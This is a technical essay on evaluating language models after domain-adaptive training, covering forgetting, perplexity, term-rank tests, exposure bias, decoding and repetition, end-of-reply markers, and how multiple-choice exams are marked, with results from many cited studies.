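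If the same happens in continued pretraining, it matters a great deal, because the purpose of continued pretraining is to teach unfamiliar facts. But the two kinds of training differ, because a fine-tuning pair teaches the model to answer a question with a fact, while a document only teaches it that the fact appears in a certain context. The runs on Japanese and English abstracts give some direct evidence on continued pretraining. In the language of training, the models lost about 4% of the items and gained 23% to 34%. However, the items were four-option questions about the field itself, so they could not show whether a model invents answers, and they did not cover unrelated facts.

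*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Thomson Reuters, gives some reason to worry less, although it too examined training other than continued pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical, and tested whether the models made claims that the supplied documents did not support or repeated common misconceptions. Taken together, the two measures worsened only slightly. The study did not vary how much of the training data was new to the models, so it does not contradict the earlier result.

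A developer can check for this directly by collecting a few hundred questions, from both inside and outside the field, that the starting model answers correctly in its own words, then asking them again after training.

### Knowing more and answering worse

The finding that training on raw text can make a model more knowledgeable but less able to answer questions comes mainly from Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*. They continued the pretraining of LLaMA-7B on biomedical abstracts, financial news or court opinions, then tested each model both after fine-tuning it on examples of each task and with only a prompt to specify the task.

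With fine-tuning, the adapted models scored higher than the original models in all three fields. The average rose from 64.2 to 66.5 in biomedicine, from 79.9 to 80.9 in finance and from 42.0 to 45.4 in law. When the models were prompted without fine-tuning, the average fell from 44.2 to 41.7 in biomedicine and from 58.6 to 57.6 in finance. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the models had gained knowledge but had become worse at responding to questions. They suggest that documents from one field contain too few kinds of exchange for a model to retain this ability.

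"Adapting Large Language Models via Reading Comprehension" describes the harm to the model's ability to answer questions from prompts as drastic, but most of its results show less harm than that. In law, the average score from prompts rose slightly, from 34.2 to 35.0. The clearest harm was on PubMedQA, a biomedical reading test, where the score fell from 59.6 to 52.6, and from 59.6 to 51.1 in a 13-billion-parameter version of the model. The evidence of added knowledge is also modest, since scores on a separate probe of factual knowledge rose by 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.6 in law.

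Later papers tend to repeat the conclusion without these qualifications. *TransformLLM* (2024), which adapts models to law, cites a significant drop in prompting performance as a notable drawback of training on raw text, although law was the field in which LLaMA-7B showed no average drop. LLaMA-7B was also a base model, so the earlier study provides little evidence about how an instruction-tuned assistant loses its chat behaviour.

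To remedy this, Cheng and colleagues followed each document with exercises drawn from it. A program creates these by searching for simple patterns, without needing a language model. It uses the title as the answer to a request for a summary, and turns two sentences joined by "Therefore" into a question about whether one implies the other. It also turns specialised terms from a sentence into a request to write a sentence containing them. Each document yields about two exercises. The researchers also mixed in general instructions, meaning requests and responses unrelated to the field. The table gives the average scores from prompts.

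| Further training | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw documents | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Raw documents and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Documents with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Documents with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The full recipe did best in every field, but in finance and law most of the gain came from general instructions. Those instructions alone raised the scores by 3.6 points in each field. Adding the domain documents and exercises brought a further 1.2 points in finance and 0.7 in law. Biomedicine was the only field where the domain text accounted for most of the improvement, with a further gain of 4.0 points. A team that adapts a base model could easily credit the corpus for a rise in scores that training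 on general instructions would have produced more cheaply.

### Training in one stage

Developers usually train a model on documents first and then on questions and answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, argue that this changes the kind of text abruptly twice, and that each change causes forgetting. For their Chinese medical model, they turned the whole corpus into questions and answers and did all the training in one run.

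The researchers began with about 5.25 million medical documents in Chinese and English. For each document, ChatGPT wrote a question in Chinese and then answered it based on the document. They added 142,000 real medical questions from the public, with answers by GPT-4, and trained base versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese model family, on the combined set.

The run starts mostly with the rewritten documents and moves gradually towards the public's questions. At each step, the probability of drawing from source i is

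P(i) = nᵢ · β^Kᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ · β^Kⱼ,

where nᵢ is the number of unused items in that source, Kᵢ is its priority, and β sets how strongly priority counts. Take 1,000 rewritten documents with priority 2, 1,000 public questions with priority 0, and β = 2, the value the researchers used. The weights are 4,000 and 1,000, so the first draw is a document with probability 80%. As the documents run out, the balance shifts. By the time about 160 documents and 630 questions are left, the two are roughly equally likely. The model did much worse when the researchers mixed all the sources evenly, and also when they went through them almost strictly in order.

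The one-stage model outperformed a two-stage model built from the same medical corpus and public questions by 5.3% to 23% on six test sets. The largest gains were in written answers and conversations. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging the stages, because the two-stage model was trained on the original documents and the one-stage model on ChatGPT's rewritten versions, which were in one language and style and already had the form of answers. A further experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues indicated that this rewriting was crucial to the improvement. GPT-4 also judged the written answers, and may have favoured the one-stage model because it had been trained on millions of answers from a closely related system.

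The approach suits a team that starts from a base model and has the resources to rewrite its corpus. The researchers automatically compared the generated answers with the source text to limit rewriting errors, but they still warn against using the finished model for medical advice.

### Abilities, defaults and formats

Most of these studies measure loss of ability by the share of questions a model gets right. CapTrack, the benchmark collection that Thomson Reuters later used to measure forgetting in its own models, covers more. It sorts 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified, into three groups:

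- what a model can do when the prompt is ideal, such as recalling facts, reasoning, using supplied documents and working in other languages
- what it does by default, including how much it writes, how much of the relevant information it covers, and whether it attempts a task at all
- how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by producing valid structured output, using tools, citing sources and keeping to what was agreed earlier in a conversation

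The same fault in an answer can have different causes. If a support model omits a safety warning, it may not have learned the warning, its answers may have become shorter, or it may have failed to follow an instruction to include one. More domain text would help only in the first case.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues applied CapTrack to seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model for law and for medicine using instruction fine-tuning, preference training, or both in sequence. None of the results come from continued pretraining.

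Even so, these results show that ordinary scores can miss a large loss in another ability. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 0.7% on a test of instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. The next table shows each family's average change from the starting models after instruction fine-tuning on the legal mixture.

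| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Performance on factual recall and basic skills such as mathematics and coding fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models. The Llama models' performance in other languages fell by 29.4%, and their ability to keep track of a conversation fell by 16.6%. Larger models did not consistently show smaller declines.

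A law firm might welcome some of these changes, such as shorter answers with fewer bullet points, but the drop in coverage suggests that the shorter answers also left out relevant information. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini compared each fine-tuned model's answers to patients' questions with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. All seven fine-tuned models lost more often than they won, with win rates between 9% and 42%, although several had improved on medical classification tasks.

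The percentages are relative, so the same drop in points makes a model that started with a lower score look less stable. A fall from 80 points to 76 counts as −5%, while a fall from 20 to 16 counts as −20%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for 14 of the 52 measures. When the researchers repeated those measures with other judges, the relative changes typically varied by about 1 percentage point, too little to explain the larger drops.

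Preference training did much less damage than instruction fine-tuning. It caused an average loss of 2.7%, against 12.7%, when the amount of data, the mix of fields and the learning rate were matched. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. When they applied this after instruction fine-tuning, the models recovered some of what they had lost. In Llama, for example, the fall in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

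Specialised content does not seem to have been the main cause. When the researchers replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data, some abilities held up better and others worse, with no overall advantage. The training method seems to have mattered more. Instruction fine-tuning trains a model to imitate fixed text, and no term in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. The same is true of continued pretraining, which usually involves far more text, so similar drift would be unsurprising. This is an inference, and the size and pattern of the changes could be quite different when the model is trained on court opinions rather than answers.

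Direct evidence on this point is scarce. The CapTrack paper lists 13 earlier studies of forgetting, and only two of them concern continued pretraining. One tested only whether the model kept its factual knowledge, and the other also tested robustness and output format. Neither measured the length or completeness of the model's answers, or whether it could keep track of a conversation. The German medical models are among the few that researchers have trained further on raw documents and then checked for faults in their written answers.

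## Scoring held-out text, and how live generation differs

Developers usually test an adapted model first on held-out text, meaning documents from the field that they kept out of training. The test is easy to run because it uses the same loss calculation as training and needs no exam questions, graders or users.

### Perplexity

The usual way to report the result is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, L:

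PPL = exp(L).

A model with a perplexity of 9 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from nine equally likely options. Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so comparisons between model families can mislead. An adapted model normally keeps its starting model's tokenizer, so their perplexities can be compared.

Perplexity can be low even when a model predicts the most important words badly, as with the loss in the earlier drug-dose example. In another invented example, a passage has 100 tokens, five of them technical terms.

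| | Number of tokens | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 95 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Technical terms | 5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| All tokens | 100 | 2.20 | 2.13 |

Perplexity improves by 7%, from exp(2.20), about 9.0, to exp(2.13), about 8.4, even though the model's typical probability for the correct technical term has dropped from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 665. A developer can catch this drop by calculating the loss on the field's own terms separately.

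### When training on a field makes perplexity worse

Training a model on text from one field can also worsen its perplexity on held-out text from that field, as Öncel, Bethge and colleagues found in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs* (2024). They tested OLMo-1B, LLaMA-7B and three sizes of GPT-2, all small or old by current standards. They trained each model for one pass over a single field's text and compared its perplexity before and after. Ten of the fields came from Wikipedia, such as agriculture and philosophy, and ten from scientific papers, such as superconductivity and algebraic geometry. Training improved perplexity on the science fields and worsened it on the Wikipedia ones. The researchers plotted the fields with the largest changes, so these results don't show how often training worsens perplexity.

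The damage tended to be more severe where the field's text resembled the model's original training text, and less severe in larger models. The small rise in loss that Gururangan and colleagues reported for news in 2020 fits this pattern, since news overlaps more with RoBERTa's original text than biomedicine does. Öncel and colleagues advise developers to compare a field's text with the model's original training text before deciding whether to adapt the model.

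The cause is unclear. In *Domain adapting LLMs*, a later blog post, co-author Çağatay Yıldız attributes the damage to overfitting. But an overfitted model normally does better on text it has already seen, and for some Wikipedia fields GPT-2's loss also rose on the first 3% of its training text. The learning rate may have been too high for material that the models already predicted well, but the study did not test this.

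To find out which tokens were responsible, the researchers compared OLMo-1B's perplexity on each distinct token before and after adaptation, using 128 passages of 4,096 tokens. Most of the worsening came from a few tokens unrelated to any field, especially the newline character. Adaptation made the model worse at predicting newlines in every field, and newlines are common enough to weigh heavily in the average. After training on high energy physics, the model was better at predicting "asymptotic" and "projections" but worse at "specifically" and "complete". Overall perplexity can therefore hide either a gain or a loss in predicting the field's vocabulary.

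Öncel and colleagues treat newlines as uninformative, which is reasonable for measuring a model's knowledge of physics. But in generated text, newlines separate the steps of a procedure and the rows of a table, so a change in how the model predicts them could affect its answers. The study measured only perplexity and did not examine generated text.

### Ranking a field's own terms

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, propose scoring only the field's vocabulary. Their program builds the test from scientific papers, without a person or language model writing the questions. It extracts about 300 key phrases, such as "reinforcement learning", from the abstracts in a field and merges near-duplicates. It then searches the full papers for sentences close in meaning to each phrase and lists the frequent words in those sentences, leaving out any word that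 appears with more than 80% of the phrases. For "reinforcement learning", the list includes "policy", "critic" and "replay".

Finally, the program cuts each sentence just before one of the listed words. One prompt ends with "involved the use of an Experience", and the word to predict is "Replay". Each key phrase gets 50 such prompts.

The score is the correct token's rank when the model's vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. If the correct token is "Replay" and it is the third most likely, its rank is 3. The researchers discard the best fifth and the worst fifth of the ranks and average the rest. They prefer rank to probability because instruction tuning changes how concentrated a model's probabilities are, which makes them hard to compare between base models and chat models.

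As a check, the researchers took 281 prompts by hand from a deep learning textbook and ran six base models on both these and the program's prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, but only across six models and in one field, artificial intelligence, where the researchers had also developed the method. In the other three fields, they compared the program's prompts with a set written by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's prompts for artificial intelligence had a correlation of 0.91 with the textbook set.

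Sharma and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-2 7B on different fields and tested them all on terms from artificial intelligence. Versions trained on related text, such as papers on computational linguistics, did better than versions trained on unrelated text, such as materials science. Across these versions, rank correlated at 0.97 with the Claude-written test, and perplexity correlated less strongly. When they trained one model on twelve fields in turn, moving gradually towards artificial intelligence, the ranks eventually improved as expected, but perplexity showed no clear relation to the ranks.

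This makes term ranking a better guide than perplexity alone to what the model learned from its corpus. But the evidence covers only academic text and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The program also discards words of one or two characters, so it would never test whether a model can predict a dose of "5" or a unit such as "mg". A hospital would have to change that rule before using the method on prescribing guidelines.

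Rank can also improve without changing what the model writes. If the right term moves from rank 40 to rank 5, the score improves a lot, but a model that always writes its most likely token still writes something else. When a term has several tokens, the program supplies the correct earlier ones before scoring the next, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

### Teacher forcing and live generation

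Teacher forcing means giving the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Both continued pretraining and perplexity measurement use it. In live generation there is no correct text to supply, so the model continues from what it has already written.

The manual for the fictional P-40 pump says "hold the green button for six seconds". Suppose that after "hold the", an adapted model gives "red" a probability of 0.5 and "green" 0.4. With teacher forcing, the test records a loss of 0.92 for "green", then adds "green" to the context even though the model preferred "red". "Six seconds" is easy to predict after "hold the green button for", so the sentence gets a respectable score.

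In live generation, the model writes "red". It then continues from "hold the red button for", a phrase from the manual's section on emergency shutdown, so it writes "two seconds" and describes how to shut the pump down. The same error that added 0.92 to the loss at one position in the held-out text makes the rest of this answer wrong.

Live generation differs from held-out scoring in other ways too. Decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, can change the output a great deal. The model must also end its own output, whereas a held-out document has a fixed end. Generation starts from a user's message inside a chat template rather than from the opening of a document.

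### How errors could compound

A simple calculation shows why length might matter. If each token has a probability e of being an error that spoils the answer, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of one token in a thousand (e = 0.001), about 39% of 500-token answers would fail (P = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). At the same rate, only 5% of 50-token answers would fail, so a developer who tests with short replies could miss most of the problem. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this form of the argument to Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of current language models.

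The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster in subjects where the model is weak. Suppose that one answer in ten is on such a subject and has a 1% risk of error per token, while the rest have no risk. The average risk is still 0.1% per token, but only about 10% of 500-token answers fail instead of 39%.

It also assumes that the model never recovers. If the model later corrected half of its errors, the effective rate would be 0.05% and about 22% of answers would fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that the formula describes transformers, the design behind current language models, only loosely, because they can look back over everything they have written. It cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text, which is hard to reconcile with errors accumulating steadily.

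The assumption that errors are permanent still appears in new work. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of distance between a model's output and a reference text that can never shrink as the two get longer, so later tokens cannot make up for an earlier error. This measure suits a prescription with a wrong dose better than an explanation in which the model corrects its own mistake.

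### The dispute over exposure bias

The formula assumes a constant error rate. But the model was trained only on human text, so it may handle its own mistakes badly and make errors at a higher rate as it writes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this problem exposure bias. During training, they gradually replaced the correct words with the model's own, and got better translations, summaries and image captions. But they also trained the model directly on the scores used in the test, so reducing exposure bias may not account for all of the improvement. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design.

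Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on how bad the effect could be. Let ε be the model's average error per token when the preceding text is correct, and T the length of the output. The total error R in live generation then lies between two bounds:

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the total number of errors could be anywhere from 1 to 100. It is at the lower bound if the model does no worse after its own text than after correct text, and can reach the upper bound if errors make later errors more likely.

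In one experiment to see where a real model falls, the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens. Its error was the difference between its predictions and those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for an ideal writer. The total error grew almost with the square of the length, close to the pattern of the upper bound. When the most likely token was always chosen, the model's error was over 60% higher than it would have been after correct text.

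Perplexity barely reflected this. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error per token after correct text, which is almost true by definition, but only at 0.40 with the error per token in live generation. However, the stand-in for the ideal writer was a small model and may have predicted poorly after strange or repetitive text.

He, Zhang and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue articles after 20 to 60 words of either real text or text it had generated. If exposure bias were serious, the model should do much better after real text, and the advantage should grow as the opening text gets longer. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the advantage was about 1% or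 less and did not grow meaningfully. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations 3.61 for quality after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own.

Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the real text, the automatic quality score fell by only 6% to 10%, and the effect faded as the model kept writing. They call this self-recovery. They acknowledge a weakness in their measures, since a model that ignored its context completely would pass.

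The studies used different settings, which may explain part of their disagreement. He and colleagues drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities and looked at fairly short texts. Arora and colleagues found their largest effects in longer texts generated by searching for the most likely output, although they still found 39% excess error with ordinary random sampling. Their error measure also has no upper limit, so a few contexts where the two models disagree sharply can dominate it.

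Self-recovery offers limited reassurance for a support or medical model, because the raters in the study by He and colleagues judged grammar, informativeness and logic, not whether the statements were true. If a model wrongly writes "hold the red button", the most fluent continuation is an accurate description of the wrong procedure.

Recent work still finds a gap between error in live generation and error with teacher forcing, mostly in distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared a distilled model for images and text with its larger teacher and found that this gap widened as responses got longer. But the study added up the error over all tokens, so the gap would widen even if the model were worse by the same small amount at every token. *DistillLens* (2026) still uses a version of Arora and colleagues' measure. None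 of these studies tested a model after domain-adaptive pretraining.

Adaptation could make exposure bias worse. Reinforcement learning in post-training scores text the model has written, much as Ranzato and colleagues' method did, and so trains it to continue from its own output. Continued pretraining returns to teacher forcing alone, which could weaken that ability.

### Decoding and repetition

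The simplest decoding method, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Beam search follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a p of 0.9 keeps the first three.

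Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after finding that decoding for the most likely text produced repetitive, bland output. Unrestricted sampling sometimes picked very unlikely tokens and produced nonsense, such as the invented word "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird.

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice mattered for GPT-2. In the table, excess error is the error added when the model continues its own text. The repetition score covers sequences of four tokens and runs from 0, for no repetition, to 1.

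| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (5 candidates) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k (k = 100) | 35% | 0.17 |
| Nucleus (p = 0.94) | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

Every row except the last comes from the same model, with the same perplexity on held-out text, so perplexity can't show whether a model will repeat itself at the settings its users get. But the table doesn't show that a high temperature is safe for a medical assistant. It doesn't measure accuracy, and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, which may produce more wrong doses.

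Arora and colleagues concluded that the repetition came from accumulating errors, not from faults in the trained model. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, disagree. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on mathematics contest problems. They counted a response as looping if the same long string appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned to imitate. If the smaller model had learned perfectly from QwQ-32B, it would loop no more often.

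Pipis and colleagues propose that one reason a model repeats itself is that it can't distinguish the useful next step from other candidates. Suppose that in the training text, a useful new step follows 70% of the time and a restatement of an earlier one follows 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five 14%. The restatement, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models' responses were still longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues regard it as a stopgap. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest, which suggests that developers should include difficult requests when they test for loops.

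Repetition in the training text may also contribute to repetitive output. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between the two in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, and reduced the problem by limiting the model's attention to repeated words during training. Manuals and contracts often reuse the same warnings and clauses, so removing duplicates from the corpus could make the model's writing less repetitive as well as save computation.

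Pipis and colleagues saw little looping in several ordinary instruction-tuned models, but continued pretraining may bring it back. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a billion tokens of general text in Traditional Chinese, adapting it to a language rather than a specialised field. The table shows some of the results, with repetition again measured over sequences of four tokens.

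| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 0.103 | 0.552 |
| Repetition, English prompts | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 0.95% | 83.5% |
| MMLU (English exam) | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| C-Eval (exam in Traditional Chinese) | 32.9 | 33.4 |

Both exam scores rose while the model became far more repetitive in the language it had just trained on. When a user asked about Mexico City, it kept repeating a sentence about the city's long history and rich culture.

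The two models' scores are hard to compare because the starting model answered nearly all the Chinese prompts in English, so its score of 0.103 mostly measures repetition in its English. Llama 2's tokenizer also splits many Chinese characters into several tokens, which makes short repeated sequences more likely, although repetition over sequences of eight tokens rose just as sharply, from 0.039 to 0.491. The adapted model may have learned to write Chinese without learning to write it as an assistant would. A model adapted to legal or medical text could have the same problem if it adopts the style of its training documents.

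### Stopping and the chat template

Raw documents contain no end-of-reply marker. At each position, training raises the probability of the true next token and tends to lower the rest, so on such text it only ever lowers the marker's probability. The change is tiny in the middle of a manual, where the marker was already very unlikely, but the effect may carry over to the end of a chat reply.

This could explain why the technician's support model described earlier gave four correct steps and then added one for a different pump. Suppose that after the fourth step, the starting model gives the end-of-reply marker a probability of 0.95, while the adapted model gives the marker 0.4 and the number that begins a fifth step 0.5. Greedy decoding from the adapted model will then produce a fifth step every time. The score on held-out manuals doesn't measure this change, because the marker doesn't appear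 in them.

A developer can test for this with little compute by putting a few hundred good answers into the chat template and comparing the probability each model assigns to the marker at the end. A large fall after continued pretraining is a clear warning, but the check uses teacher forcing, so it won't show whether the model ends its own answers properly.

Software causes some runaway replies, for example through the template errors described earlier. Stop markers can also cause them. In some model families, such as Llama 3, the token that ends a document is different from the one that ends a turn, and a program that checks for only one of them may let the model run on. If the starting model also runs on in the same program, the program is the more likely cause.

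Live generation needs its own test, with the template, decoding settings and length limit that users will get. The developer can give the starting model and the adapted model the same requests and count the replies that hit the length limit, repeat a long passage, contain stray template markers, switch language or continue with an invented message from the user. A program can do most of this counting without an expert grader.

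A test with few replies can easily miss rare faults. If 1% of a model's replies run on, a test of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300 replies, the chance falls to about 5%.

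## Scoring exam questions

Developers mostly use multiple-choice exams to test what an adapted model knows, because a program can mark thousands of answers without an expert. But the score depends partly on how the program decides which option the model chose.

### Three ways to mark the same answer

Suppose an exam includes this question: "A patient with heart failure develops a dry cough on ramipril. Which drug should replace it?" The options are (A) enalapril, (B) verapamil, (C) losartan and (D) digoxin. The correct answer is C. Enalapril is in the same class of drugs as ramipril and tends to cause the same cough.

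The program can give the model only the question and compare how likely the model is to continue with each drug name. Suppose the tokenizer splits "enalapril" into two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and "losartan" into three, each with a probability of 0.4. The full names then have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.064. If the other two drugs are even less likely, the program records A. Some programs use the average loss per token instead, to avoid penalising long options, and here that would change the answer to C.

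The program can also show the model all four lettered options and read the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. Suppose the most likely first token is "The", at 0.80, followed by B at 0.07, C at 0.05 and A at 0.03. The program compares only the option letters, so it records B.

The program can also let the model write out a response and then extract the letter from the text. Here the model starts with "The", explains that the cough is a side effect of ramipril's whole class of drugs, and concludes that the answer is C. The same model, with the same weights, has now given three different answers, A, B and C, depending on the scoring method.

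In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable first letter differs from the written answer. They gave MMLU questions to six general chat models and told them to reply with a single letter. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by written answer and 34.9% when scored by first letter. For Mixtral-8x7B, they differed on 9.0% of questions, and the two accuracies were within half a percentage point. In its written answers, Llama-2-7b-chat refused every question on moral scenarios, but scoring by first letter still recorded a choice for each one.

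Letter probabilities can also be too sensitive to the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included a sample answer of "C" in a set of opinion questions, Llama-2-70b-chat's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were generally more robust to changes in the questions than answers chosen by letter probability.

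None of these models had been adapted to a field, and the problem may be worse for models that have been. Continued pretraining can change how a model begins its replies, which could change a letter-based score even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Option-probability scores can also fail to show a decline, as in the fine-tuning experiments described at the start, where they barely changed while scores on written answers collapsed.

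### Removing the options

A developer can also leave out the options altogether. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, let the model write its own answer, then ask another model only whether it means the same as the reference answer. They compared this with other methods on hard mathematics questions, where a program can check written answers reliably. Agreement with that program is measured by Scott's π,

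π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of answers on which two sets of marks agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model taking the test was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Marking method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option's text | 0.07 |
| Choice from all the options | 0.26 |
| Separate true-or-false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
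| Written answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to the reference answer by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |

A small model given the reference answer graded answers better than a far larger model without it. The same was true on science and general-knowledge questions, where people also graded the written answers. Recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

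Multiple-choice scores overstated the mathematics model's ability, partly because the options contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues measured this effect by training a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. An adapted model could therefore gain a few points by learning what correct options tend to look like. A developer can check for this by testing the original and adapted models with the questions hidden.

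Answer matching also has limits. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions in their human study because, without the options, they were too vague or had several correct answers. Many clinical questions have this problem. For example, "What is the most appropriate next step?" may have four defensible answers, only one of which is among the options. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could be marked correct by giving several answers at once, and they studied only general models.

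### Comparing medical models with their starting models

Whatever the marking method, an adapted model's score means little without its starting model's score on the same questions. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with their starting models on 13 sets of exam questions, including licensing exams and the medical subjects of MMLU. They also tested two models that handle images, which improved no more consistently than the language models.

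Each prompt contained three solved questions before the one to answer. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so the researchers chose a prompt separately for each model and exam. They tried up to 110 combinations of layout and solved examples on a separate set of questions and kept the best. If a medical model came with a recommended layout, they used that layout and varied only the examples.

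They then tested whether each difference could be due to chance. They drew a new exam of the same size from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two models. They did this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences included zero, they counted the result as a tie.

On an exam with 135 questions, the size of the MMLU anatomy test, an adapted model might correctly answer 18 questions that the starting model gets wrong, and miss 12 that the starting model gets right. It would then be ahead by 6 questions, or 4.4 percentage points, which a paper could easily report as an improvement. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 12.4 points. Because that range includes zero, the result doesn't establish that either model is better.

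Jeong, Garg and colleagues found that the adapted models won in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Each case is one pair of models on one exam. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten pairs and added questions about hospital notes, such as what an abbreviation means in context. The table combines the main results of the two papers.

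| Test | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, written answers | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Exam questions, letter probabilities | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, written answers | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The first three rows are for prompts with three solved examples. The third row covers only 30 cases, ten pairs on each of three datasets, because the notes in the other datasets were too long to fit in a prompt with the examples.

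Results differed widely between models, which the overall figures don't show. BioMistral-7B won on 46.2% of the exams and lost on none, though its starting model was weak. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 92.3% of them.

When the models only had to rank the answer letters, their losses fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, but their wins hardly changed. Many of the losses therefore seem to come from how the models wrote their answers. The program marked a reply wrong if it named several options or repeated the whole list. On the clinical notes, BioMedGPT-LM-7B often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. A developer who wants to measure only medical knowledge might prefer the letter scores, but those scores leave out the written answers that users read.

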